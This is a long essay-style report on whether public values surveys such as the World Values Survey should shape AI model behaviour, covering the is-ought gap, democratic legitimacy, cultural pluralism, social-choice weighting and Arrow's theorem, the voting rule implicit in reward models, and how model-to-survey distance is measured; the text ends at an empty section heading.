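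A designer can't tell from any of this how a model should treat a teenager who wants to defy her parents or a patient who wants to refuse treatment. To find out, researchers would have to ask people the usual questions about authority, autonomy and risk, then show them pairs of replies to such requests and ask which one an AI should give. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that people's survey answers predict which replies they would prefer, and used those answers to decide which reply would suit them. If answers to the value questions predicted people's choices in such a study, within countries as well as between them, developers would have a much better reason to use the surveys to guide AI behaviour.

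## Deciding how much authority survey answers should have

Suppose researchers ran such a study in Libya and found that most people want an AI to say that homosexuality is wrong. The developer would know what the public wants but would still have to decide whether the model should say it. A young gay man in Tripoli who asks a chatbot whether something is wrong with him has more at stake in that decision than most respondents.

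The inference from public opinion to a model's behaviour depends on a premise that often goes unstated, the second of these three lines:

1. Most people in country C accept X.
2. Models used in C should accept whatever most people in C accept.
3. Therefore, models used in C should accept X.

A survey can show what people value, but interviewing more people won't establish what developers ought to do. The philosopher David Hume pointed out this gap between "is" and "ought" in the eighteenth century. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, apply it to moral beliefs, which they treat as observable facts about the people who hold them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore don't close the gap by keeping only the survey items about what people ought to do. "Most people think children ought to obey" is still a fact about people, and those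 people could be mistaken, as Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*.

The word "accept" also covers several kinds of behaviour. A model could report that most Libyans condemn homosexuality, help a believer explain why, or itself tell the young man that he is doing wrong. The report only has to be accurate, but condemning him requires the second premise.

### Democratic legitimacy

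One argument for the second premise is that people should have a say over a powerful technology that affects them. Gabriel explains that voting is an attractive way to give them that say because it may lead to better decisions, it treats voters as equals, and under majority rule more people live by rules they have endorsed. Voting can also make those rules legitimate, which a good argument for them can't do by itself.

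But a values survey differs from a vote because the respondents didn't know that a company might use their answers to instruct a chatbot, nobody presented them with the opposing case, and they can't reverse the result at the next election. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) instead favors principles that emerge from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. Even votes have limited authority, since many constitutions stop majorities from removing basic rights.

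A defender of using surveys can reply that the realistic alternative is a decision by a few employees of an AI company. In a country without free elections, a survey may be the only time anyone has asked people what they think. This is a good reason to consult surveys but not to let them settle the question, just as a court consults expert witnesses without letting them decide the verdict. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, conclude that democratic control of AI's values is harder to defend than people usually assume, and that leaving the matter to moral experts fails too. They propose combining expert judgement and public participation with institutional safeguards.

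### Respect for cultures

People who argue for matching models to local culture usually start from the harm of imposing a foreign one. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels argues that no single idea of the good life suits all peoples, so aligning AI with "universal values" must mean recognising that belief systems differ. Gardels quotes Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, who worries that American models are shaping how other countries understand the world. Appealing to human rights doesn't fully answer this worry, because critics accuse even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberal values, as Johnson and colleagues note.

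It is hard to decide who speaks for a culture. Gardels illustrates Chinese values with a 2023 order from the country's internet regulator that AI-generated content should embody "core socialist values" and must not subvert state power. That is the government's demand, and Chinese users might choose differently. A survey would be a better guide to their views, but a national average leaves many people out, since even on sexuality most of the variation in views is within countries. If it is wrong for a San Francisco company to impose its values on Libyans, defenders of local culture need to explain why a Libyan majority may impose its values on a man in Tripoli who disagrees.

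They can reply that respecting diversity doesn't mean accepting everything. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, distinguish pluralism from relativism, as do Johnson and colleagues. Pluralists hold that several conflicting values can be legitimate, while relativists deny that there are any shared standards. A pluralist can want a model to follow local custom on how to address an elder but refuse to help with persecution. This position is reasonable, but distinguishing the two cases requires an argument about harm, which the survey doesn't provide.

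Gabriel adds two practical reasons to look beyond national opinion. Decent people with different moral codes often come into conflict, and building a separate model for each code could make those conflicts worse. AI may also be hard to divide by country. For example, a Libyan student in Malta who writes to his family through a chatbot could reasonably expect either the Libyan or the Maltese version.

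### Fairness between users

A company that serves some users' values and neglects others' seems unfair, which might be a reason to follow the views of the whole population. Following them would give every opinion equal weight, including opinions about how other people should live. Gabriel, drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, warns that automatically counting such preferences, for example beliefs about other people's sexuality, can restrict those people's freedom.

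If 950 of 1,000 people say homosexuality is never justifiable and 50 disagree, a count of opinions favours the 950. But almost nothing in their lives changes if a model gives one man a kind answer in private. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk on alignment, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The man's claim to run his own life is much stronger than his neighbours' claim to run it for him.

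The 950 deserve fair treatment too. A devout mother who asks what her religion teaches about homosexuality is entitled to an accurate answer without a lecture. Fairness requires the model to help both her and the young man with their own lives, which it can do without using the national average.

### Humility about moral truth

Developers may be wrong about morality, so perhaps they should defer to the judgement of many people. The French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem gives this idea a precise form. If 1,001 people independently judge a yes-or-no question and each has a probability $p$ of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

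$$P = \sum_{k=501}^{1001}\binom{1001}{k}p^k(1-p)^{1001-k}$$

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 people judge a question independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is wrong just as often. The theorem therefore helps only if we already have reason to think that people are more often right than wrong on the question. Its independence assumption also fails when people learned the same view from the same schools, preachers and criminal code. Surveying more of them measures their opinion more precisely without making it more likely to be true.

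A defender could say the same about AI developers, who are fewer and often have similar backgrounds. That is right, so humility is a reason to distrust both groups. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, and concludes that we shouldn't tie AI "too closely to the morality of the present moment". A cautious developer could prefer the behaviour that does least damage if it turns out to be wrong. Giving the man in Tripoli accurate information and letting him make up his own mind is safer in this sense than telling him he is wicked.

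### Principles that people could accept for different reasons

Gabriel thinks developers need to find a fair way of choosing principles for AI, but don't need to find the true moral theory. Even if they found it, they couldn't count on persuading everyone else, and building it into AI would impose it on people who disagreed. Gabriel considers three ways of choosing principles fairly.

One approach is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. Human rights are the main candidate. One person may support them because life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering. A second approach is to ask what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. A third is to decide through voting and public discussion.

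The consensus may be too limited to guide a chatbot. Duties not to harm people have wide support but leave open what a helpful answer should contain, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa and South and Central America were under-represented. Values surveys reach many more ordinary people, so they could help test whether a supposed consensus is real.

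*A Matter of Principle?*, a later paper by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), puts more emphasis on justification. It rejects two common targets, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects. On this account, the right target is the set of principles that fair processes produce. Matching a survey seems to fail the same test, because the fact that most people there agree doesn't give the man in Tripoli much reason to accept a model that condemns him.

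The weakness of this account is that no fair process yet includes everyone AI affects, and companies are releasing models anyway. In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to give morally controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. If they are right, that is a reason for models to take sides less often on such questions, whatever the surveys show.

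### Preferences as evidence

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to aligning AI with preferences at all, whether one person's or a whole population's. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that those preferences change with the context. Knowing that someone has a preference doesn't show whether it is morally acceptable. They conclude that developers should treat preferences as information about something else that matters.

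In one example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence that users would enjoy the model, but poor evidence about whether it should generate the stories, because the question left out the law and the interests of the copyright holders. The World Values Survey has a similar limitation. It asks whether homosexuality can be justified, and someone can answer "never" without considering what an AI model should say to a frightened teenager.

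Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and they want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on those standards. They suggest that a general assistant should help people make informed choices, avoid pretending to know which of two options is better when the choice is hard, and refuse to help harm others. They think developers already do something like this, since the people who rate model answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

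This ideal of a good assistant relies heavily on autonomy, so one could object that it quietly assumes a contested value. In the surveys, people seem to disagree less about autonomy for themselves than about granting it to others, which partly answers the objection. The ideal is therefore most controversial in cases like that of the father who wants to control his adult daughter, and the standards for those cases would need to be negotiated, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for.

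### Answers shaped by repression

A list experiment can help to detect people who hide their views out of fear, but not people who sincerely believe what a repressive society taught them, because they aren't hiding anything.

Philosophers call preferences formed in this way adaptive. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than luckier people. A woman who has never had a chance of a good job may honestly agree that men have more right to one, and a gay Libyan may honestly say that homosexuality is never justifiable. Developers who trained a model to follow these answers would be treating the effects of discrimination as a reason to continue it.

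A developer could try to address this by asking what people would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. Gabriel notes that this requires a corrective filter, so the developer no longer simply follows the data, and that a well-informed person can still want harmful things. The filter is also easy to abuse. Upbringing shapes everyone's values, in Sweden as well as in Libya, so a developer could dismiss any unwelcome answer as an adaptation to circumstances.

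I think a developer can avoid most of this problem by limiting what the survey answers are used for. If the developer rules out using the woman's belief about jobs as a reason to give her, or any other woman, less help in finding work, nobody has to decide whether that belief is authentic. If she asks for advice on running a household because that is the life she wants, the model can help with that too.

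### Homosexuality as the hard case

Majority views that deny rights to a minority are harder to handle, because they may be sincere, well informed and stable. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a model can reflect majority values and still seriously burden minorities, and says that developers need a way to tell legitimate pluralism from preventable harm.

A human-rights consensus gives the man in Tripoli some protection. Many traditions support the idea that people deserve protection from physical violence, which counts against a model helping anyone attack him. This doesn't settle what the model should say about homosexuality, because the surveys find no consensus on that subject. The veil of ignorance probably settles more. People who didn't know whether they would be gay or straight, or devout or secular, would have good reason to reject a model that helps expose gay people to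 the police, and also reason to reject one that sneers at religion.

Some of what the man needs to know is a matter of fact. The World Health Organization removed homosexuality from its list of diseases in 1990, so a model can tell him that he isn't ill, however his neighbours answered the survey. Their answers are still useful to him because they suggest that telling his family could be dangerous. Homosexuality is also a crime in Libya, so the model should warn him to be careful about who can read the conversation.

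If his mother asks how to make him change, the model can take her distress and her faith seriously and explain what her religion's scholars teach, but it should still refuse to help her report or confine him. For the same reason, a conservative Muslim in Stockholm, whose views are unpopular there, can ask for help in following his faith without the model first trying to persuade him to adopt typical Swedish views.

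### Four uses for a survey

How much authority a survey needs depends on what a developer uses it for.

| Use | Example | What the survey can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding common ground | Checking whether people in many countries condemn theft | A reason to think that the shared view is right |
| Warning that a default is parochial | Noticing that a model treats one country's attitude to guns as normal | A decision on whether to change the default |
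| Setting a default | Deciding how much to mention family in advice about a job offer | Limits on the harm to people whom the default doesn't suit |
| Settling the answer | Answering "What do most Libyans think about divorce?" | Nothing further, if the data are sound |

To count as common ground, a principle needs support in each country and among the minorities it affects, not just from a worldwide majority. People also need to mean similar things by it, whereas they mean different things by "democracy".

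The safest use of survey answers is to warn developers about parochial defaults, because they can investigate a warning without being told what the result should be. Johnson and colleagues found that the early GPT-3 recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and they used survey data to help interpret changes of this kind. Surveys can also correct the assumption that models always lean secular. When Benkler and colleagues told a later OpenAI model to answer as people from eight countries, it made the Japanese and the Czechs sound much more traditional than they are. This is a good reason to stop the model from misrepresenting them, but it doesn't show that the model's own advice should become more secular. Johnson (2026) similarly argues in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluation should describe a model's values without prescribing them.

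A survey can reasonably set a default when several answers are acceptable, the user can easily change the default, and nobody else is made worse off. The survey also has to be recent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that standard training optimises a model against a fixed snapshot of preferences while people and societies keep changing. Views on homosexuality have changed quickly enough in some places that a default based on old answers could fail even to describe what people there now think.

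A survey shouldn't settle any question except one about public opinion itself. A developer who lets it settle other questions has accepted the second premise in full, but none of the four arguments for that premise supports it without limits.

### What developers do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company revised the document in October 2026 and organised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms.

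Those two defaults can conflict. Supporting the young man's agency means helping him choose for himself, but the norms around him condemn one of the choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. That guidance would matter most when agency and local norms conflict.

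OpenAI also asks the public about model behaviour directly, which it calls collective alignment. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It said their views had led to some changes but weren't yet broadly representative. The World Values Survey now requires a larger sample than that from most individual countries. But the pilot participants were judging what an AI should do, which makes their answers more relevant than survey answers about obedience in children. The exercise is still closer to a consultation than a vote, because OpenAI writes the Spec and decides which suggestions to adopt.

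Anthropic describes the character and behaviour it wants from its model Claude in a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It also asks Claude to act in ways that people from many different traditions would have reason to welcome. This is close to Gabriel's idea of principles that people with different values could accept, and quite far from matching the opinions of any one population. This approach is weak because Anthropic and Claude have to judge what those people would have reason to welcome, though a values survey could show them where they have misjudged.

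OpenAI comes closest to matching local culture in its work with governments. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises localised systems that reflect "cultural norms and values" and describes a pilot for students in Estonia. Localisation may change a model's language or tone but can't override binding rules or alter the balance of facts. OpenAI also rules out enabling persecution, and says ChatGPT will tell users when it omits something for legal reasons and what kind of information is missing. These limits would protect the man in Tripoli from the worst outcomes. But the policy doesn't explain how OpenAI will find out what a country's norms are, or whose view it will follow if the government and the public disagree.

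## Choosing whose answers count and how to combine them

A developer who uses survey answers to set a default has to decide whose answers to use and how to combine them into one instruction. Suppose three countries have populations of 1,400 million, 60 million and 10 million. In a survey, 60% of people in the largest country and 20% in each of the other two agree that adult children should live near their ageing parents. Overall support is (60 + 20 + 20)/3, or 33%, if every country counts equally, and (840 + 12 + 2)/1,470, or 58%, if every person counts equally. The choice of weighting therefore determines whether a majority agrees, even though the survey answers are the same.

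Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides the problem into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers have to settle all three in advance and can't leave them to a vote or to the AI, because somebody has to decide who takes part in the vote. American women, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

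### Users, citizens or everyone affected

Suppose the chatbot has 40 million users in the large country, 30 million in the middle one and 5 million in the small one, and that users support the statement at the same rate as their compatriots. Counting users gives (24 + 6 + 1)/75, or 41% support, so the majority is against the statement again. Real users probably differ from their compatriots, which could move the figure either way.

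The argument for counting only users is that they asked for the advice and have to live with it, but the advice often affects other people too. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. The passengers may want to go fast, while everyone else would prefer less pollution, and the car's programming can change its energy use per mile by about 13%. In the invented example, the people most affected by a reply about moving abroad may be parents in their seventies who have never used a chatbot.

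A government that commissions a model for public services might count only citizens' answers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, that would exclude most residents. The government would also need different data, since the WVS covers residents, including noncitizens.

### Countries, groups or individuals

Giving each country equal weight makes the result depend on where the borders are. Suppose half of the large country's people live in the countryside, where 90% agree with the statement, and half live in cities, where 30% do. If the country split along that line, there would be four countries, with support of 90%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The average would rise from 33% to 40%.

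A developer could also collect people's views first, group those who think alike, and give each group its own system. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this to a dinner party that can't agree on a restaurant and splits up. Separate systems aren't always possible, because a national government may need one system for everybody. Systems with different goals may also come into conflict.

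Fitting a model to each user separately removes the need to weight people's answers. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a model fitted to one person can narrow the information that person sees and reinforce what they already think. For example, a model fitted to someone who has decided to emigrate might leave out the case for staying, which may be what that person most needs to hear.

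### Weights

| What counts equally | Weights (large : middle : small) | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Each country | 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% |
| Each user | 40 : 30 : 5 | 41% |
| The square root of each population | 37 : 8 : 3 | 51% |
| Each person | 1,400 : 60 : 10 | 58% |

The square-root rule is a compromise that the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 for voting in international assemblies. When countries count equally, one person in the small country has as much influence as 140 people in the large one. Weighting countries by the square root of their population reduces that to about 12.

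A developer who pools equal-sized national samples without weights is also counting countries equally, and gets 33%.

Weighting countries by population suits a claim about what humanity thinks, but it would give India and China together more than a third of the weight in a worldwide target. Weighting countries equally makes more sense for checking whether a default is parochial, since common ground needs support across countries. If each country gets its own target, the developer doesn't have to weigh countries against one another.

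Individuals' answers needn't count equally. Conitzer and colleagues mention giving more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who have influenced one another, and leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI. Giving experienced people more weight is easier to defend when they are checking facts than when they are answering questions about values, such as what children owe their parents.

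### Four targets from the same answers

Suppose a user writes that her parents are 75 and that she has been offered a job abroad. The developer treats agreement with the statement as advice to stay and disagreement as advice to go. So that the answers can be averaged, suppose also that everyone who agrees rates the statement 9 out of 10 and everyone who disagrees rates it 2.

| Target | One target, counting people | One target, counting countries | Large country's own target | Own target in each of the others |
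|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Stay | Go | Stay | Go |
| Average rating | 6.1, a mild push to stay | 4.3, a mild push to go | 6.2, a mild push to stay | 3.4, a firmer push to go |
| Answers in proportion | "Stay" in 58% of replies | "Stay" in 33% of replies | "Stay" in 60% of replies | "Stay" in 20% of replies |
| Range of views with at least 25% support | Both cases | Both cases | Both cases | Only the case for going |

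With a single target, users in all three countries get the same advice. If the developer counts each person equally and follows the majority, users in the middle and small countries get advice that 80% of people in their country reject. Separate targets would give most of these users advice they agree with. But the share of all 1,470 million people who disagree with the model's advice would fall only from 42% to 39%, because most of them live in the large country.

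Averaging the ratings produces lukewarm advice that matches nobody's opinion, since no respondent gave a rating near 6. If the model instead gives an answer 58% of the time because 58% of respondents support it, two sisters who ask the same question about the same parents have a 49% chance of getting opposite advice.

Setting out the range is the only one of the four that gives the same result here whether we count people or countries. The user gets the case for staying and the case for going whether support is 33% or 58%. The result does depend on the minimum support a view must have to be included. With a minimum of 15%, users in the two smaller countries would also see both cases.

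In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules by which society accepts any number of options and excludes the rest. They prove that a fixed approval threshold is the only rule that judges each option independently of the others, treats people and options even-handedly, and never penalises an option for gaining approval. But a threshold can't distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from the strong objection of a united minority.

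Their alternative gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. A group with a share $s$ of the population can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer more than a fraction $1-s$ of the available options to it. Suppose there are ten candidate replies to the woman with the job offer. The 42% who reject the duty to live near parents could block up to four of them, if they all disapproved of those four and preferred the other six. If they disagreed about which replies were worst, they might not be able to block any.

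Presenting a range of answers also takes space, so this kind of pluralism doesn't suit one-word answers, as Shetty and colleagues point out. Some decisions still need a rule that picks one option. For example, a model moderating comments must either block a comment or publish it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. People often cite its best-known result, the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, as a reason to think that AI can't be aligned with a whole society. Arrow's theorem needs at least three options, so it doesn't apply to the choice between staying and going. May's theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents as its counterpart, is more encouraging. It shows that with two options, majority rule is the only method that treats voters alike, treats the options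 alike and responds to every change of vote. It doesn't determine whether the voters should be people or countries.

With three or more options, Arrow asked for a method that turns people's rankings into a collective ranking and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a proper ranking, never a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
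- If everybody prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, whatever they think of C.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions. The last, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is usually the one to give up. An example from Conitzer and colleagues, with 23 voters and three options, shows the consequences of giving it up. Here the options can be three replies to the woman with the job offer: stay, go, or go for one year as a compromise.

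| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stay | Go | Compromise |
| 4 | Stay | Compromise | Go |
| 9 | Go | Compromise | Stay |
| 4 | Compromise | Stay | Go |
| 2 | Compromise | Go | Stay |

Under the Borda count, a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. The compromise wins with 25 points, ahead of "go" with 24 and "stay" with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the compromise because it has the fewest first places, and "stay" then beats "go" by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the replies two at a time and finds a cycle: "stay" beats "go" 12–11, "go" beats the compromise 13–10, and the compromise beats "stay" 15–8. It discards the narrowest result, the 12–11 win for "stay", so "go" wins.

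All three methods treat the voters equally, but each picks a different reply. The Borda count also breaks the last condition, because it ranks "go" above "stay" even though "stay" would win 12–11 if the compromise weren't available.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training AI from human feedback while treating everyone equally. This is right if it means that equal treatment doesn't single out one rule. Many rules treat people equally, so a developer has to choose among them and give a reason.

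There are also several ways around the theorem:

- **Ratings instead of rankings.** Arrow's framework uses only the order in which people put the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry shows that ranking options by their median grade meets all his conditions, once they are restated for grades. The WVS already collects ratings from 1 to 10 on many subjects. The catch is that a 7 has to mean roughly the same to everyone, which the invariance tests give reason to doubt across countries.
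- **Options along a line.** If people differ only in how far along a line they want to go, and like options less the further they are from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle. The first four voters in the table break this pattern by ranking the compromise last. If they put it second, it would beat both other replies.
- **Lotteries.** Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, note that Arrow's theorem covers only methods without an element of chance. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other reply, or mixture of replies, beats on average. For the 23 voters it is "go" 64% of the time, "stay" 27% and the compromise 9%.

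When one option beats every other, a maximal lottery always chooses it. With only two options and 58% support for "stay", it would tell every user to stay, while answering in proportion would tell about 58% of them to stay.

### The voting rule already inside training

Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use social choice theory because developers already combine people's preferences, usually without saying how. They expect an explicit method to produce fairer systems, miss fewer important considerations and win wider acceptance. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several replies to each prompt, and a stated rule combines the rankings before training begins. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative population would rate a reply, and the developer combines the predictions.

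Halpern and colleagues identify the voting rule hidden in standard training, where a reward model learns to score replies from people's choices between pairs of them. If the model had complete data and could give every reply any score, it would rank the replies by their Borda scores, meaning how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. That favours replies that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. If developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, the method becomes the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a reply wins. Among the 23 voters, each reply wins one contest, so all three tie.

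Adding a reworded copy of one option can change the winner of a Borda count. This matters for language models, which can easily produce the same advice in several wordings. Suppose the developer adds a slightly worse paraphrase of "go", which everyone ranks immediately below the original. With four options, first place is worth three points. "Go" now gets 47 points and the compromise 35, so adding the paraphrase makes "go" win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, though the developer still has to define how similar two replies must be to count as near-duplicates.

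Pairwise choices also don't show how strongly people feel. A population that hardly cares and one split between two passionate camps can produce the same 50–50 result. Survey ratings would show the difference.

People may start to exaggerate once they know how a developer will use their ratings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If that person answers 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. WVS respondents have had little reason to exaggerate so far, but a campaign group might if it knew the answers steered a popular chatbot.

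Baum is less hopeful than Conitzer and colleagues, arguing that designers who follow "society's view" still have to make ethical choices of their own, because different ways of combining views can lead to very different behaviour. The two positions are compatible. Social choice theory can show that a rule favours compromise or is easy to manipulate, but whether a woman deciding about her parents needs compromise is an ethical question.

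### Whose safety ratings count

Developers often pay people to rate whether content is safe, and use the ratings to train or test models. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 candidate records for datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from, and found eight.

Researchers assigned raters in eight datasets to the zones of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. In six of the datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The improvement was small, with zone explaining on average under 5% of the remaining differences between raters. This fits the evidence that most disagreement about values is within countries.

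A small average effect can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In most of the datasets they could test, about 10% of items qualified. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries marked it as harmful, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

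The 10% figure is rough because a quadrant needed only three raters. If two of three raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe and none of three in another does, the researchers' formula gives a 0.64 probability that only the first quadrant objects, which is above their cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would exclude that item and lower the overall share of such items to about 3%.

Recruiting raters from one part of the world therefore hides some objections. But requiring a model to avoid everything that any one quadrant considers unsafe would give each quadrant a veto over what all the others can read, and could rule out harsh criticism of a church everywhere.

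### How the combining rule changes a model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how a model's behavior depends on whose ratings a developer uses and how the developer combines them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven models on different versions of the data and had another model score the trained models' replies for toxicity.

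| How they handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Keeping every rating instead of the majority's lowered it by 0.084, so in this experiment how the ratings were combined mattered more than the raters' gender.

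Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the quantity of data might also explain their results. Keeping every rating provides about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply, and requiring full agreement discards most of the replies. They describe equalising the amount of data when they compared groups of raters, but not when they compared these rules. Quantity can't easily explain why averaging did so well, though, since averaging also leaves one rating per reply. Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean fairer representation, so a developer who wants to represent people fairly would also need to check whether the model's replies had moved closer to what each group wanted.

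### People the surveys miss

Weights can correct for having too few young men in a sample, but they can't supply the views of people whom nobody interviewed. If interviewers in the middle country can't reach 10% of adults and find 20% support among the rest, support among all adults could be anywhere from 18% to 28%.

A missing country matters much more under some weights than others. Suppose a fourth country of 100 million people has never taken part in the survey. If every person counts equally, its answers could move support for the statement only to between 54% and 61%, so a majority would still support it. Support could fall anywhere between 25% and 50% if every country counts equally instead. A developer who treats countries equally therefore has more reason to worry about the gaps in the WVS. Saakyan and colleagues add that the survey's data are out of date for some of the countries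 it does cover.

Children are the largest group that the WVS leaves out by design. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so leaving children out could shift the values a model is meant to follow. Parents can speak for some of their children's interests but are unlikely to be neutral about how obedient children should be. Future generations can't answer surveys, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people whose preferences are hard to obtain may need representatives.

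Using a language model to predict the missing people's answers is risky. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict how each quadrant would judge an item. On the one dataset that covered all four quadrants, the models didn't consistently do better than always answering "unsafe". They were more useful for finding items on which the quadrants were likely to disagree, so a developer with a limited budget could use them to decide which questions to ask the missing people first.

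## Measuring how far a model is from a surveyed population

Once a developer has chosen a population and a rule for combining its answers, they can check how far an existing model's answers are from the population's before training anything. Researchers usually give the model the same survey and compare its answers with the respondents'. The result depends heavily on how they collect the model's answers and which measure of distance they use.

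### Putting a questionnaire to a model

Some survey questions, such as those about the respondent's neighbourhood or health, make little sense for a model. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) dropped these from the WVS, along with questions about particular countries' parties, and kept 101 questions.

Researchers then need to ask each question many times, because a model can give different answers to the same words. If obedience appears in 40 of 100 answers, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. At the same rate with only 20 answers, it is about 21 points. Repeating one wording averages out chance but not the effect of the wording, so ten wordings with ten runs each are more informative than one wording with a hundred. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) averaged results over eight versions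 of each question, which varied the scenario, the description of the value and the instructions. Tests in other languages should use the survey's own translations.

Researchers commonly get percentages from a model in one of three ways. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability that the model assigns to each option. Other studies run the model repeatedly and count its answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) shows the model five examples and then has it write out the percentages itself.

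How researchers collect a model's answers can matter more than which model they test. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 was an average distance of 0.14 from the countries in the WVS. Wedgwood and colleagues found a distance of about 0.34 between the later GPT-5.4 and the countries they tested. The studies used different questions and countries, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Wedgwood and colleagues collected only one answer per question in each condition, and a single answer can't match a divided population. A model that tells every user that family is very important can still give a realistic spread of opinion when asked for percentages.

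Refusals also complicate the measurement. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer 21% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 1%. To compare the models fairly, the researchers kept only the questions that all ten had answered, which removed eight questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions. A developer should report the refusal rate next to the distance, because a model can look close to a population by declining questions on which its answers might differ from the population's.

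### Distance measures

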